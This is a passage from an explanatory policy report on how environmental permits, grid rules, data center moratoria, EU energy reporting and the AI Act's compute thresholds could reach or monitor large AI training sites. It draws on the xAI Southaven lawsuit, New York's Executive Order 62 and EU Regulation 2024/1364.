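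Brown ruled on October 19 that the government could join the case but could not end it by itself. She found no plausible reading of the Clean Air Act that gave the government this power, and she did not share its constitutional doubts. In her view, Congress meant people to be able to sue even when federal and state authorities decline to enforce the law. A comparison with the False Claims Act supports her reading. That statute, which lets private people sue over fraud against the government, expressly allows the government to dismiss their suits, while the Clean Air Act has no such clause.

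The judge also held that the government had appealed too early, and gave it until October 23 to file a formal pleading if it wanted to take part, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026) reports that the government met the deadline with a complaint asking her to declare that the suit cannot proceed over its objection. She had rejected that argument four days earlier, but the new filing may help the government bring the question back to the Fifth Circuit, which has not decided it.

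On October 30 Brown denied xAI's own motion to dismiss. She decided three issues, which Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) sets out:

- The NAACP has the right to sue under the Clean Air Act.
- The turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's air plan. Brown accepted that the state regulator had told xAI otherwise, but held that its view did not bind the court.
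- Citizen suits do not take executive power from the president, because the plaintiffs sue in their own name over harm to themselves. Nor do they break the private nondelegation doctrine, which limits Congress's ability to hand government power to private parties.

The second ruling removes xAI's main excuse for having no permit, but it is not a finding that xAI violated the Act. The plaintiffs must still prove their case, including the potential emissions. Brown's rulings do not bind other courts, and the Fifth Circuit could still reverse them.

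### What an injunction would change

The NAACP wants the court to stop the turbines until the companies have permits, order the best available controls and impose penalties. By early November, Brown had not granted the emergency injunction the plaintiffs requested in May.

An injunction would cut off one source of power. The 27 turbines in the complaint could supply about half of Colossus 2's estimated IT power of 946 MW. If the later turbines are of similar size, 69 turbines could generate about 1,260 MW, more than all the site's computers draw. xAI's warning about Grok comes from a party to the lawsuit, but on these figures a sudden shutdown would interrupt a lot of computing.

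An order to stop the unpermitted turbines would not forbid any training. xAI could continue training on grid power, with the permanent turbines that Mississippi approved in March 2026 as they come online, or at another site. It could also restart the same turbines once it had permits and controls. In a similar dispute in 2025, the NAACP threatened to sue over unpermitted turbines at Colossus 1 in Memphis. The county health department then issued a permit for 15 of them, and xAI kept the data center running.

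Brown might also find violations and still let the turbines run for a while. Judges weigh the public interest before granting an injunction, and the Supreme Court has given military needs great weight in those decisions. In Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo (1982), the Navy had dropped bombs into the sea off Puerto Rico without the required water permit. The Court held that a judge could order the Navy to apply for one while its exercises continued. In Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council (2008), the Court lifted limits on the Navy's use of sonar, although the sonar might harm whales. The national-security argument is therefore more likely to defeat an injunction than it was to get the case dismissed.

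xAI's position is weaker than the Navy's, because the company is a private supplier with other customers. Its own brief says that the Southaven facilities also support Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The Clean Air Act lets the president exempt federal facilities from many of its requirements when the country's "paramount interest" demands it, but that exemption does not cover a contractor's power plant.

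The temporary turbines may be gone before the case ends, and an order to switch them off would then have no effect. A state order sets a retirement date for each one, and xAI told the Fifth Circuit in October that it had already removed nearly a dozen. But the state has given some of them five extra months because the permanent turbines are late. In July the company said that removing them all would take a year, according to Campbell's *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas turbines* (2026).

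The court could still impose penalties for past violations, up to $124,426 per violation per day. A single violation lasting a year would cost at most about $45 million, or 0.2 percent of the $20 billion that xAI plans to spend in Southaven. If the judge counted each of the original 27 turbines separately, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion a year. She can set a lower penalty, and the state's assurance to xAI would probably count in the company's favor.

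### Water permits

A data center that cools its machines by evaporation needs a supply of water and somewhere to send the mineral-laden water left over. State law governs the supply, and in many states a company needs a permit to pump large amounts of groundwater. Officials can refuse the permit or limit how much the company pumps to protect the aquifer and other users. If the site buys water from a city instead, the city's decision whether to serve it has much the same effect.

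In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the land for Project Blue, a large data center campus planned outside the city. Annexation would have given the site access to city water. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, switched to an air-cooled design that needs very little water and sought electricity from the local utility. As with Google's project in Santiago, the redesign saved water without reducing the computing the site could do.

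The federal Clean Water Act governs the disposal of cooling water. An operator that pipes polluted water into a river or lake needs a discharge permit, and residents can bring a citizen suit if the operator has no permit or exceeds its limits. Most data centers send the water to a public sewage works instead. The works has to comply with its own permit, so it can refuse water it cannot treat.

In Quincy, Washington, a farm town with several large data centers, the existing treatment plant could not handle the minerals in Microsoft's cooling water. The town and the company built a separate plant, which opened in 2021 and sends cleaned water back to the data centers. Microsoft needed this expensive plant to keep growing there, but it did not have to run fewer computers.

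### Grid connections

A large data center also needs permission to draw power from the grid. Grid operators and energy regulators consider whether the network can carry the extra load without blackouts or new power lines. They do not usually decide under environmental statutes. A refusal can still be a harder obstacle than a missing water permit, because a developer can cool computers without much water but cannot run them without electricity.

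Ireland has used this power more openly than most countries. Data centers took 22 percent of its metered electricity in 2024. In November 2021 the energy regulator told grid operators to consider whether a proposed data center was in a congested area, could generate its own power and could reduce demand when supplies were short. EirGrid, which runs the national transmission system, then effectively stopped offering new connections around Dublin.

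In August 2024 South Dublin County Council refused Google permission to build another data center on its Dublin campus, partly because the electricity network lacked capacity. Google's existing buildings there kept running.

The regulator replaced the near-freeze with a new policy in December 2025. A new data center must now have generators or batteries, on site or nearby, that can match its full demand. After a transition period, it must also cover 80 percent of its yearly electricity use with new renewable power generated in Ireland. These conditions make projects more expensive and slower, but they do not limit computing. A developer that meets the first condition with gas turbines faces the same problem as xAI in Mississippi, because the turbines need their own permits and give objectors something else to challenge.

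Grid rules seldom apply to sites that are already connected. A 2025 Texas law is an exception. It requires loads of 75 MW or more that connect after that year to reduce their demand in a grid emergency or let the utility disconnect them. Such emergencies usually last hours. Developers lose little work because they save copies of a model at intervals during training and can resume from the last one. They can also switch to backup generators if their air permits allow it.

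### Which tool reaches a training cluster?

| Tool | Who can invoke it | How fast it acts | Does it reach running sites? | How to comply without training less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air permit | EPA and states; residents through a citizen suit | Up to a year for a permit; a lawsuit can take longer | Yes, if equipment has no permit or exceeds its limits | Fit controls, or use grid power or permitted turbines |
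| Water withdrawal or supply | State agencies and city utilities; residents can object | A refusal works at once; permits take months | Sometimes, through drought limits or renewals | Cool with air, recirculate water or use recycled water |
| Water discharge | EPA and states; residents through a citizen suit | Months for a permit; a lawsuit can take longer | Yes, if the operator has no permit or exceeds its limits | Treat the water and reuse it |
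| Grid connection | Grid operators and regulators | A refusal works at once; connections can take years | Rarely, mainly in emergencies | Generate power on site or add batteries |

The air and water statutes that allow citizen suits give residents the most independent power, because residents can go to court even when every responsible official supports the data center. In Southaven, the state regulator, the governor, the EPA and the Justice Department all sided with xAI, and the case still continued. But 259 days passed between the NAACP's notice and the October 30 ruling without an order to stop any turbine. In that time, a developer could complete two 90-day training runs and most of a third.

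Refusing a data center a grid connection avoids this delay because it happens before the computers are running, but residents cannot refuse the connection themselves. They can only try to persuade a regulator whose job is to maintain a reliable power supply.

Operators can usually comply by buying different equipment. They would have to train less only if the substitutes were scarce, for example if a site had no grid connection, could not get permitted turbines for several years and belonged to a company with no spare computers elsewhere. Gas turbines and grid capacity are in short supply, so a particular company could be in this position for a while.

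## Can a government pause all new data centers while it studies them?

A moratorium lets officials stop every large data center in their territory without finding fault with any particular site, whereas refusing a permit stops only one project. New York has had a statewide moratorium since July 2026, and many cities and counties have adopted their own. So far, courts have mostly ruled on how officials adopted a pause and which projects it covers, rather than on whether a government may pause construction at all.

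### New York's executive order

On July 14, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62, which directed the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to set aside applications to build or expand data centers that can use 50 MW or more. The freeze covers only discretionary permits, and only where the department had not yet declared the application complete, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*. Existing data centers keep running. Towns can still grant their own approvals, but a site of this size will usually also need a state permit, such as an air permit for its backup generators.

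During the freeze, the Department of Public Service, which oversees utilities, is preparing a generic environmental impact statement, a single study under SEQRA of a whole class of projects. It will cover energy demand, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities, and the public can comment. The freeze ends when the department submits the final study. Hochul expects that to take about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out that her order sets no deadline. If the study runs late, the freeze continues automatically.

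The order exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. ISOC LIVE's *New York State E.O. 62* lists quantum computing, biomedicine and Empire AI, a computing consortium, as examples of research. These exemptions depend on what the computers do, so the order does not regulate facilities by footprint alone. An AI company might argue that a site devoted to training experiments is "primarily" for research, and state officials would then have to decide whether commercial AI development counts.

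A developer could also use a site in New York just below the 50 MW threshold to train a model with roughly as much compute as a recent frontier run. With current chips at 30 percent utilization, a site that draws 50 MW for 90 days can perform about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

New York had few data centers to begin with (Izaguirre, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*, 2026). But by May 2026 developers had asked to connect nearly 12,000 MW of data centers to its grid, and more than two-thirds of those requests arrived in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). Companies may never build much of this capacity, and Hochul has said she worries, among other things, that utilities will pay for new equipment to serve customers who don't arrive.

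The legislature had already passed a broader measure, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, on June 4, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The Act would bar the state for one year from issuing certain permits for data centers above 20 MW, and would set lasting rules on electricity rates, energy efficiency and benefits for host communities. Hochul had called data centers "a local decision for municipalities" a few weeks before she issued her narrower order, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hochul to sign one-year ban on data center construction*.

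On December 2, the bill had not yet reached the governor, and its supporters were arguing that the order was too weak, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026).

A governor can withdraw an executive order at any time, and cannot use one to override a statute. State law gives the environmental department deadlines for handling permit applications, so a developer could argue that Hochul had no power to tell officials to ignore them. That argument would fail against the bill, because the legislature can suspend deadlines it set.

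### Other states, counties and voters

Maine could have been the first state with a moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the one its legislature passed. Beveridge & Diamond also mention a Texas moratorium of August 3, 2026, pending a state audit. They list it among bans that states are considering or drafting and do not explain its legal force, so it may not bind developers the way New York's order does.

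Local pauses are much more common. The radio station WFAE (2026) listed seven in North Carolina's Triangle region alone, ranging from six months in Raleigh to 18 months in Cary. Because they expire at different times, a developer refused in one town has some reason to look at the next. On October 28, leaders in Chatham County asked the governor to halt data center construction statewide. *Chatham County Leaders and Environmental Activists Call for Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the organizers counted Chatham as the sixth county to make this request.

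CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures in 10 states on November 3, 2026, that would restrict data centers, and voters sided against data centers in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, as Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents mostly talked about utility bills, water and air pollution.

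### How courts test a moratorium

The most detailed ruling comes from Imperial County, in the California desert. The county's zoning already allowed data centers on some land, so staff would have had to issue permits without weighing each project's merits. In June 2026 the county's supervisors froze approvals for 45 days, and in July they extended the freeze to a year (inewsource, 2026). Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing, which wants to build what would be the state's largest data center, sued.

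In an emergency, California lets a county change its zoning without the usual steps. The supervisors must make two findings: people's safety, health or welfare faces a "current and immediate threat", and approving the projects would cause it. Judge Jeffrey Jones ruled on August 21 that Imperial County's supervisors had not made these findings properly. According to the Imperial County Superior Court's *Tentative Decision* (2026), the county found in its first ordinance only that permits "may result" in development that conflicted with rules it was still considering. In the second, it changed this to "would result" and added that approvals were imminent. Jones accepted those findings, but the county still had not identified the harm. It had cited "concerns regarding adverse effects" and mentioned nearby homes and schools without stating what would happen to the people in them.

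Jones also said that if the county had stated such facts, he would not have checked whether they were true. The supervisors could therefore repair the mistake fairly easily, for instance by writing that the pending projects would overload a particular water supply. But a judge applying this test cannot detect a pretext, because he looks only at what the ordinance states, not at whether the supervisors believed it. The company also argued that the county was improperly targeting its project, but Jones did not decide that question.

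The developer won its case against Imperial County's data center freeze, but it still has to wait for an environmental study before it can start building. *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review* (Suzuki, 2026) reports that another judge had ruled that the county illegally shielded the project from state environmental review. The county announced on August 31 that it was preparing a new moratorium (Imperial County, 2026), and it was still drafting one on September 22, according to *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze* (Dodd, 2026).

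Chatham County's commissioners adopted a 12-month moratorium in February 2026 to study data centers' effects on infrastructure, water, energy and pollution. The dispute there is over a project that was already under way, a 750 MW data center that Eco TIP West had planned for cryptocurrency miners on land zoned for heavy industry. The company says it spent more than $11 million in reliance on a county permit confirming that the zoning allowed the project, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*.

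Eco TIP mainly claims vested rights, a doctrine that lets a developer finish a project under the old rules if it has a valid approval or has spent heavily in good faith because of one. The company also argues that North Carolina lets applicants choose the earlier rules when a county changes them midway, and that state law limits counties' power to reduce the permitted uses of land. It seeks damages under the federal civil rights statute as well. A state judge has since exempted the company from the ban, according to Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*.

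Vested rights weaken a moratorium most against the developers who are furthest along. WilmerHale advises companies to obtain key permits and document their spending in case a pause comes. A government that debates a moratorium in public for months may therefore give the largest projects time to secure these rights.

Some local governments lack the power to pause construction. Hill County, Texas, adopted what appears to have been the state's first county moratorium, although Texas counties, unlike cities, generally have no zoning authority. A developer sued for $100 million. Two weeks after adopting the moratorium, the county's commissioners voted unanimously to end it and replaced it with a checklist for developers (The Texas Tribune, 2026). The developer then dropped the case in return for $100,000 in legal fees. In Forsyth County, North Carolina, a proposed moratorium failed after the county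 attorney warned of possible legal challenges, according to *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns* (Laissle, 2026).

Nashville did better in court. In October 2026, a federal judge largely dismissed the developer DC BLOX's suit against the city's moratorium (Akers, *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*). One problem was that the company had been inconsistent about which property right it was claiming (Law360, *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*). The judge dismissed the suit without prejudice, so DC BLOX can refile it.

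Developers may also argue that a pause takes their property without compensation. The Supreme Court made that argument difficult to win in Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency (2002), a case about a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe. It held that a temporary ban is not automatically a taking, but suggested that judges might be more skeptical of one lasting over a year. New York's pause could last longer than that if the study is slow.

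### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a national halt on March 25, 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced an identical bill in the House on June 24. According to its full title, the halt would last until Congress passes a law that protects the public from "the dangers of artificial intelligence". Sanders, in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, gives two alternative tests for an AI data center:

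- The site is "used for the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale".
- The site can draw more than 20 MW, and either its equipment can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or its cooling system brings liquid to the hardware.

The first test depends on what the site computes and has no minimum size. The bill does not define "at scale", so companies and officials would probably argue over smaller sites. An inspector can apply the second test by checking the power supply and cooling pipes, without knowing what the site computes. Twenty kilowatts is enough for about 14 H100 chips with their supporting hardware, so most modern AI racks would exceed it. Many scientific supercomputers would too, and Sanders did not include a research exemption like New York's.

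The halt would also be broader than New York's, because it covers "upgrading" as well as construction and would stop work already in progress. The definition of a data center includes server racks, so a company that replaced old chips with new ones at an existing site might break the law, though it could still train models on the chips it already had.

Most of the bill's findings are quotations from technology executives and researchers. Several are about jobs, and others are about catastrophe, including Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out", the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and a later call to prohibit superintelligence. Only one finding is about electricity use, and none is about water or air pollution.

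The moratorium would have no end date. To lift it, Congress would have to pass one or more laws that together meet these conditions:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, to ensure that they are safe and do not threaten, among other things, "the future of humanity".
- Workers share the economic gains from AI, and policies prevent it from displacing them.
- New data centers do not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment. They receive no subsidies and create union jobs, and the affected communities can reject them.

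One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. These conditions matter more politically than legally, because a later Congress could repeal the Act without meeting any of them.

The first condition in Sanders's bill falls short of the bill's purpose. It would require federal approval before a company releases an AI product, but not before the company trains a model or uses it internally. A developer with enough existing chips could keep doing both during the halt. The bill would also require the Secretary of Energy to publish quarterly reports on every AI data center, covering water, energy, emissions, noise, wages and other subjects, but not what models were trained there.

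Sanders added export controls to discourage companies from moving abroad. The Secretary of Commerce would have to block exports of computing hardware to countries without comparable laws if the hardware is for AI data centers or for large-scale training elsewhere.

Hochul gave quite different reasons for her pause. Thompson Hine's *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers* lists grid reliability, utility costs, fresh water and broader environmental effects among them. ISOC LIVE's account does not include danger from AI models. Her reasons fit the tools she used, since she froze state environmental permits and the study will examine the same effects. If the study finds that New York has enough power and water, she will no longer have a case for the pause, however capable AI models are by then.

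Sanders can be open about AI safety because Congress can write a new law for that purpose instead of relying on an existing water or air statute. His bill still adds environmental conditions to the safety ones, so a law that made AI models safe would not satisfy the bill if new data centers still raised electricity bills.

Congress has not passed the bill. On November 17, 2026, leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium on new AI data centers (News From The States, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium on buildup of new*, 2026). If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and supporters would have to reintroduce it.

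## What do EU reporting rules reveal about AI training?

The European Union requires operators to report each year on the energy and water their data centers use, rather than pausing construction while it studies them. These reports cannot stop a training run, but they could help officials work out where a large one might have taken place.

### What operators report

Article 12 of the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, applies to data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power. Installed IT power is the combined nominal power of a site's servers, storage and network equipment. A 500 kW site can run about 350 H100 chips and their supporting hardware, so the rule covers sites thousands of times smaller than the largest AI campuses will soon be.

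The directive requires member states to make owners and operators publish details of each site, including its name, owner, municipality, floor area, installed power, energy use and water use. Sites that serve only defense and civil protection are exempt, and operators do not have to publish trade secrets. The trade-secret exception weakens the rule considerably. Operators regard these figures as trade secrets, according to *What we’ve learned about the sustainability of data centres in Europe*, an analysis by the Green Web Foundation, which campaigns for an internet without fossil fuels.

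Operators also have to report to a European database, even if they keep the same figures from the public. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024). A delegated regulation is a set of detailed rules that the Commission makes under a power given to it in a directive. By May 15 each year, operators must send in data for the previous calendar year, either directly or through a national system. The main items are:

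- the site's name, owner, operator, municipality, type and opening date
- total energy use, with separate figures for IT equipment and backup generators
- renewable energy, and how the operator obtained it
- total water and drinking water taken in
- waste heat reused, and the temperatures at which the site runs
- a performance score for the servers, and storage capacity in petabytes
- data traffic into and out of the site, in exabytes (an exabyte is a thousand petabytes)

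The form contains no questions about AI. Operators do not report how many AI chips they have, whether the chips train models or serve users, or who the customers are. The server score comes from SERT, a benchmark of ordinary server work, and operators can estimate the score from a table of standard processors. Because AI chips do nearly all the arithmetic in a training run, this score could greatly understate a training site's computing capacity.

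At colocation sites, where customers install their own machines in rented space, the operator may collect customers' figures anonymously and so might not know which customer used the most energy.

The European Commission can see every site's report, and each member state can see those from its own territory. Both must keep individual figures confidential. The public gets only national and EU-wide totals and averages, which the Commission also shows on an online dashboard. The largest public size category is "more than 10 MW", so a bank's 12 MW data center and a 1,000 MW training campus would be in the same group.

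The Commission publishes averages for a type or size of site only if the group has at least three sites. The regulation has no such minimum for national totals. In the first round, Croatia, Hungary, Latvia and Malta had one reporting site each, so a published total for any of them would be that site's figure.

An outsider can ask for a particular site's data, but the regulation classifies it as commercially sensitive under the EU's rules on access to documents and environmental information. Those rules make an exception to this protection for information on emissions into the environment. Data on exhaust from a site's own generators would probably qualify, but data on electricity drawn from the grid is more doubtful.

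### What the first data showed

Many operators did not report in the first round, which covered 2023. In the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), consultants from EY, the Austrian Institute of Technology and Borderstep counted 770 reporting data centers, or 35 percent of an estimated 2,199. The share was 73 percent in Germany, 15 percent in Ireland and 7 percent in Sweden. Six countries supplied no usable data.

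The 35 percent is only a rough compliance rate, because the consultants took their estimate of the total number of sites largely from a voluntary online directory and could not tell how many of those sites exceeded 500 kW. About 100 of the sites that reported were below that threshold.

Some operators had technical trouble with the new system, and many colocation companies lacked their customers' data. Ireland struggled to set up its collection system. The Green Web Foundation also knew of no consequences for operators that failed to report.

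The data also contain errors. The average site reported 17,075 kW of installed IT power and 15.5 GWh of energy used by IT equipment. That equipment would use about 150 GWh if it ran at full power all year, so the averages imply that it ran at a tenth of its capacity. The medians, 1,287 kW and 5.4 GWh, imply about half, which is more plausible. A few operators may have entered their power in the wrong unit, and the consultants also suspected such mistakes.

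Most of the reporting sites were far too small for frontier training. Only 55 had more than 10 MW of installed IT power. The average site used 19.8 GWh a year in total. At that rate, it would take almost 16 years to use the 310 GWh that Epoch AI estimates was needed to train Grok 4.

### The rating label

The Commission now plans to publish some information about each data center. On September 21, 2026, it released the *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), after a first draft in March and a revised one in July. The scheme turns operators' reports into electronic labels similar to the energy labels on refrigerators.

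*EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had two months to examine the rules. That period ended around November 21 unless either asked for more time. They can reject a delegated regulation but not amend it. If neither objects, it takes effect 20 days after publication in the EU's official journal.

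The July draft, which Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) describes, grades each site from A to G on two ratios:

power usage effectiveness (PUE) = total energy ÷ IT energy

water usage effectiveness (WUE) = liters of water ÷ kilowatt-hours of IT energy

A site needs a PUE of 1.15 or less and a WUE of 0.10 or less to get an A. It gets a G if its PUE is above 1.90 or its WUE is above 1.00. The label also covers energy sources, waste heat reuse and grid flexibility. The database would issue the first labels by August 15, 2027, and anyone could look them up.

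Neither the PUE grade nor the water grade depends on how much energy a site uses or what it computes. Epoch AI's Grok 4 estimate adds 20 percent for cooling and power conversion, which corresponds to a PUE of 1.2. That would earn a B on the scale in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), which accompanied the March draft. The same estimate assumes 1.8 liters of cooling water per kilowatt-hour, which would earn a G. With recirculated cooling water, the same training could probably have earned an A for water.

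The technology industry has objected to the scheme on other grounds. Peters (2026) presents the response of the industry association CCIA in *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*. Geography does affect the grades, because cooling takes more energy in a hot climate. Under the March draft, each label would come with a document that puts such differences in context.

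That draft, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), would keep all information about individual sites confidential except what appears on the label. It would also end the reporting of data traffic, which some operators had found difficult to measure.

A bad grade could cost a data center's operator money, though it would not close the data center or limit its energy use. Linklaters expects lenders and public buyers to use the label, and the Commission also intends to use it in the sustainability assessments under its planned Cloud and AI Development Act.

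### Minimum standards

The Commission is also considering binding standards. Nordqvist (2026), in *EU publishes data-centre rating rules and opens consultation on minimum standards*, stresses that the label does not cap electricity use and that any minimum standard would need new legislation. The European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) says that a public consultation closes on December 14 and that a proposal is planned for the second quarter of 2027. The supporting study is due to run until early 2028, well after the planned proposal. Once the Commission makes its proposal, Parliament and the Council would have to agree on the law, which often takes more than a year.

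Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 already sets binding standards. It requires existing data centers to reach a PUE of 1.5 by July 2027 and 1.3 by July 2030, according to the European Commission's 2025 study. Data centers that open from July 2026 must also pass on at least 10 percent of their energy as useful heat. An operator that meets these standards can train models of any size.

An efficiency standard could even increase the amount of training. The March draft of the label rules puts Europe's average PUE at about 1.6 and the best achievable average at 1.2. Take a site whose grid connection supplies 100 MW:

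at a PUE of 1.6: 100 ÷ 1.6 = 62.5 MW for the computers

at a PUE of 1.2: 100 ÷ 1.2 = 83.3 MW for the computers

The more efficient site has a third more power for its chips. Only a limit on total energy would clearly restrict training, and the EU shows little interest in one. It wants to triple its data-center capacity within five to seven years and is preparing a voluntary agreement to speed up construction. A leaked draft would not require new green commitments from companies, according to Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026).

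### Energy in the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, covers the energy used by a model rather than a building. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to keep technical documentation that includes the computation used for training, the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. They must give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, or to national authorities, but they do not have to publish it.

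This duty applies to any model a company offers in the EU, wherever the company trained it. If xAI offers Grok in Europe, it has to document energy used in Tennessee. The energy database, by contrast, covers only sites inside the EU. This matters because the three largest AI sites in Epoch AI's ranking are all in the United States.

The Act requires providers to record how much energy they use but doesn't limit it. The amount of computation, however, can trigger binding duties. If a model's training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, Article 51 presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, which put it in the "systemic risk" category. A recent frontier run uses about ten times that much computation.

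The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite its size. If that fails, it must test the model for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

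### A year of training at 500 kW

The reporting threshold for data centers is close to the AI Act's threshold for models, although lawmakers chose them for unrelated reasons. The table assumes that a site with exactly 500 kW of installed IT power spends a whole year on a single training run. It uses the same hardware figures as the earlier conversion from energy to FLOP.

| 500 kW of IT power for one year | H100 | Current chips (Abilene) |
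|---|---|---|
| IT power per H100-equivalent | 1,420 watts | 824 watts |
| Number of H100-equivalents | about 350 | about 610 |
| FLOP at full speed | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| FLOP at 30 percent utilization | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 5.7 × 10²⁴ |
| IT power needed to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a year | 1.5 MW | 0.9 MW |
| IT power needed to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days | 6.2 MW | 3.6 MW |

At 30 percent utilization, the H100 site reaches a third of the AI Act's threshold and the site with current chips a little over half. A developer who wants to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within a year at a single European site therefore needs one large enough that it must report. If leading chips keep improving by 40 percent a year, though, a 500 kW site could reach the threshold by about the middle of 2028. A developer could also stay below the reporting size by using less precise arithmetic or spreading the run over several small sites.

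### What a regulator could infer

An official with access to individual reports could rule out many sites. At 30 percent utilization, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 GWh of site electricity on current chips, or 12 GWh on H100s. A site that used only 1 GWh in a year almost certainly did not complete such a run by itself.

A high electricity figure is much less informative. The median site in the first round used 8 GWh, so more than half used enough electricity for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on current chips. Most of these were probably running websites, company software and other ordinary services.

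The reports are more useful for finding sites that could host the largest runs. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP completed in one year needs nearly 9 MW of current chips. If every operator reported, an official could start with sites of about that size and then look for recent opening dates and heavy use. In the first reporting round, the list would have been short enough for someone to call each operator, but it might have missed a site hosting such a run because many operators did not report.

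The official would still not know what the computers had done. Suppose that a site reports 70 GWh for a year. At the same utilization, its current chips could have done any of the following:

- trained one model with 10²⁶ FLOP
- trained ten models with 10²⁵ FLOP each
- answered about a trillion chatbot questions

The yearly energy total would be the same in all three cases.

Data traffic would not reliably show whether a site trains AI either. An answer of 500 words takes up about three kilobytes, so a trillion answers would come to about three petabytes, or 0.003 exabytes. A developer could easily move more than that by copying a large video collection to the site for training. High traffic might indicate a streaming service, but the Commission will lose little information about AI training if it stops collecting these figures.

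The AI Office could learn more by comparing a site's report with the developer's documentation. If a developer claims to have used 50 GWh for training at a site that used 30 GWh in total, one of the figures is wrong. The comparison is less useful for catching a developer who understates a training run to stay below 10²⁵ FLOP, because the developer can attribute the remaining electricity to inference or experiments. The AI Act also allows developers to calculate a model's energy use from the number of operations when the actual figure is unknown. In that case, comparing the energy figure with the number of operations only checks the developer's arithmetic.

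### Can AI regulators use the energy data?

The energy rules do not mention AI regulators. The best argument for letting the AI Office see the reports is that the office is part of the Commission, and the Commission's 2024 regulation gives "the Commission" access to all of them. The regulation requires confidentiality but has no clause limiting the data's use to energy policy. Its preamble mentions "evidence-based planning and decision making", which could cover more than energy. EU data-protection law restricts the reuse of personal data for new purposes, but it does not cover a company's electricity figures.

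There are also good arguments against it. The Commission made the regulation under a directive on energy efficiency, and the same part of the preamble refers to assessing how sustainable data centers are. The regulation expressly allows the reuse of aggregated data for statistics, so a court could conclude that reusing the more sensitive data on individual sites requires separate permission. The March 2026 draft adds uses, including energy statistics and later legislation on data centers, but not the supervision of AI models.

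The Commission has also handled the data cautiously. The consultants who analyzed the first round had to sign a confidentiality declaration and received only selected, anonymized data that gave each site's country but no more precise location. Sending complete reports to the AI Office would depart from that practice, and operators could object that they had never agreed to such sharing.

The Spanish Banks case (1992) offers a possible compromise. Banks had given the Commission information under EU competition law. The EU's Court of Justice held that Spanish authorities could not use it as evidence in a national case but did not have to ignore it when deciding whether to open one. The competition rules expressly restricted how authorities could use the information, so the case does not settle the question for energy data.

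If a court applied the same approach, energy officials could tell the AI Office that a large new site was using electricity at an unusual rate, but the AI Office would then have to gather its own evidence. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and information from model providers, and the Commission can fine them for incorrect answers. This power does not extend to a landlord who only rents out the building. It also may not help with a model that a company trains but never offers in the EU, even though the electricity would still appear in the energy database.

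The Commission could make the reports more useful by asking operators about AI chips. It could defend the question as energy policy, because AI chips are a major reason electricity demand is growing. If it added the question only to monitor dangerous models, operators could allege misuse of powers, the ground in EU law for annulling an act adopted for a purpose other than the one the power was given for.

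Parliament and the Council could avoid the dispute by writing a new law that names the AI Office as a recipient and states how the office may use the data. They could use the proposal on minimum standards planned for 2027 to do this, though they would need a legal basis that covers AI supervision as well as energy.

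## Does the danger from an AI model count as an environmental effect?

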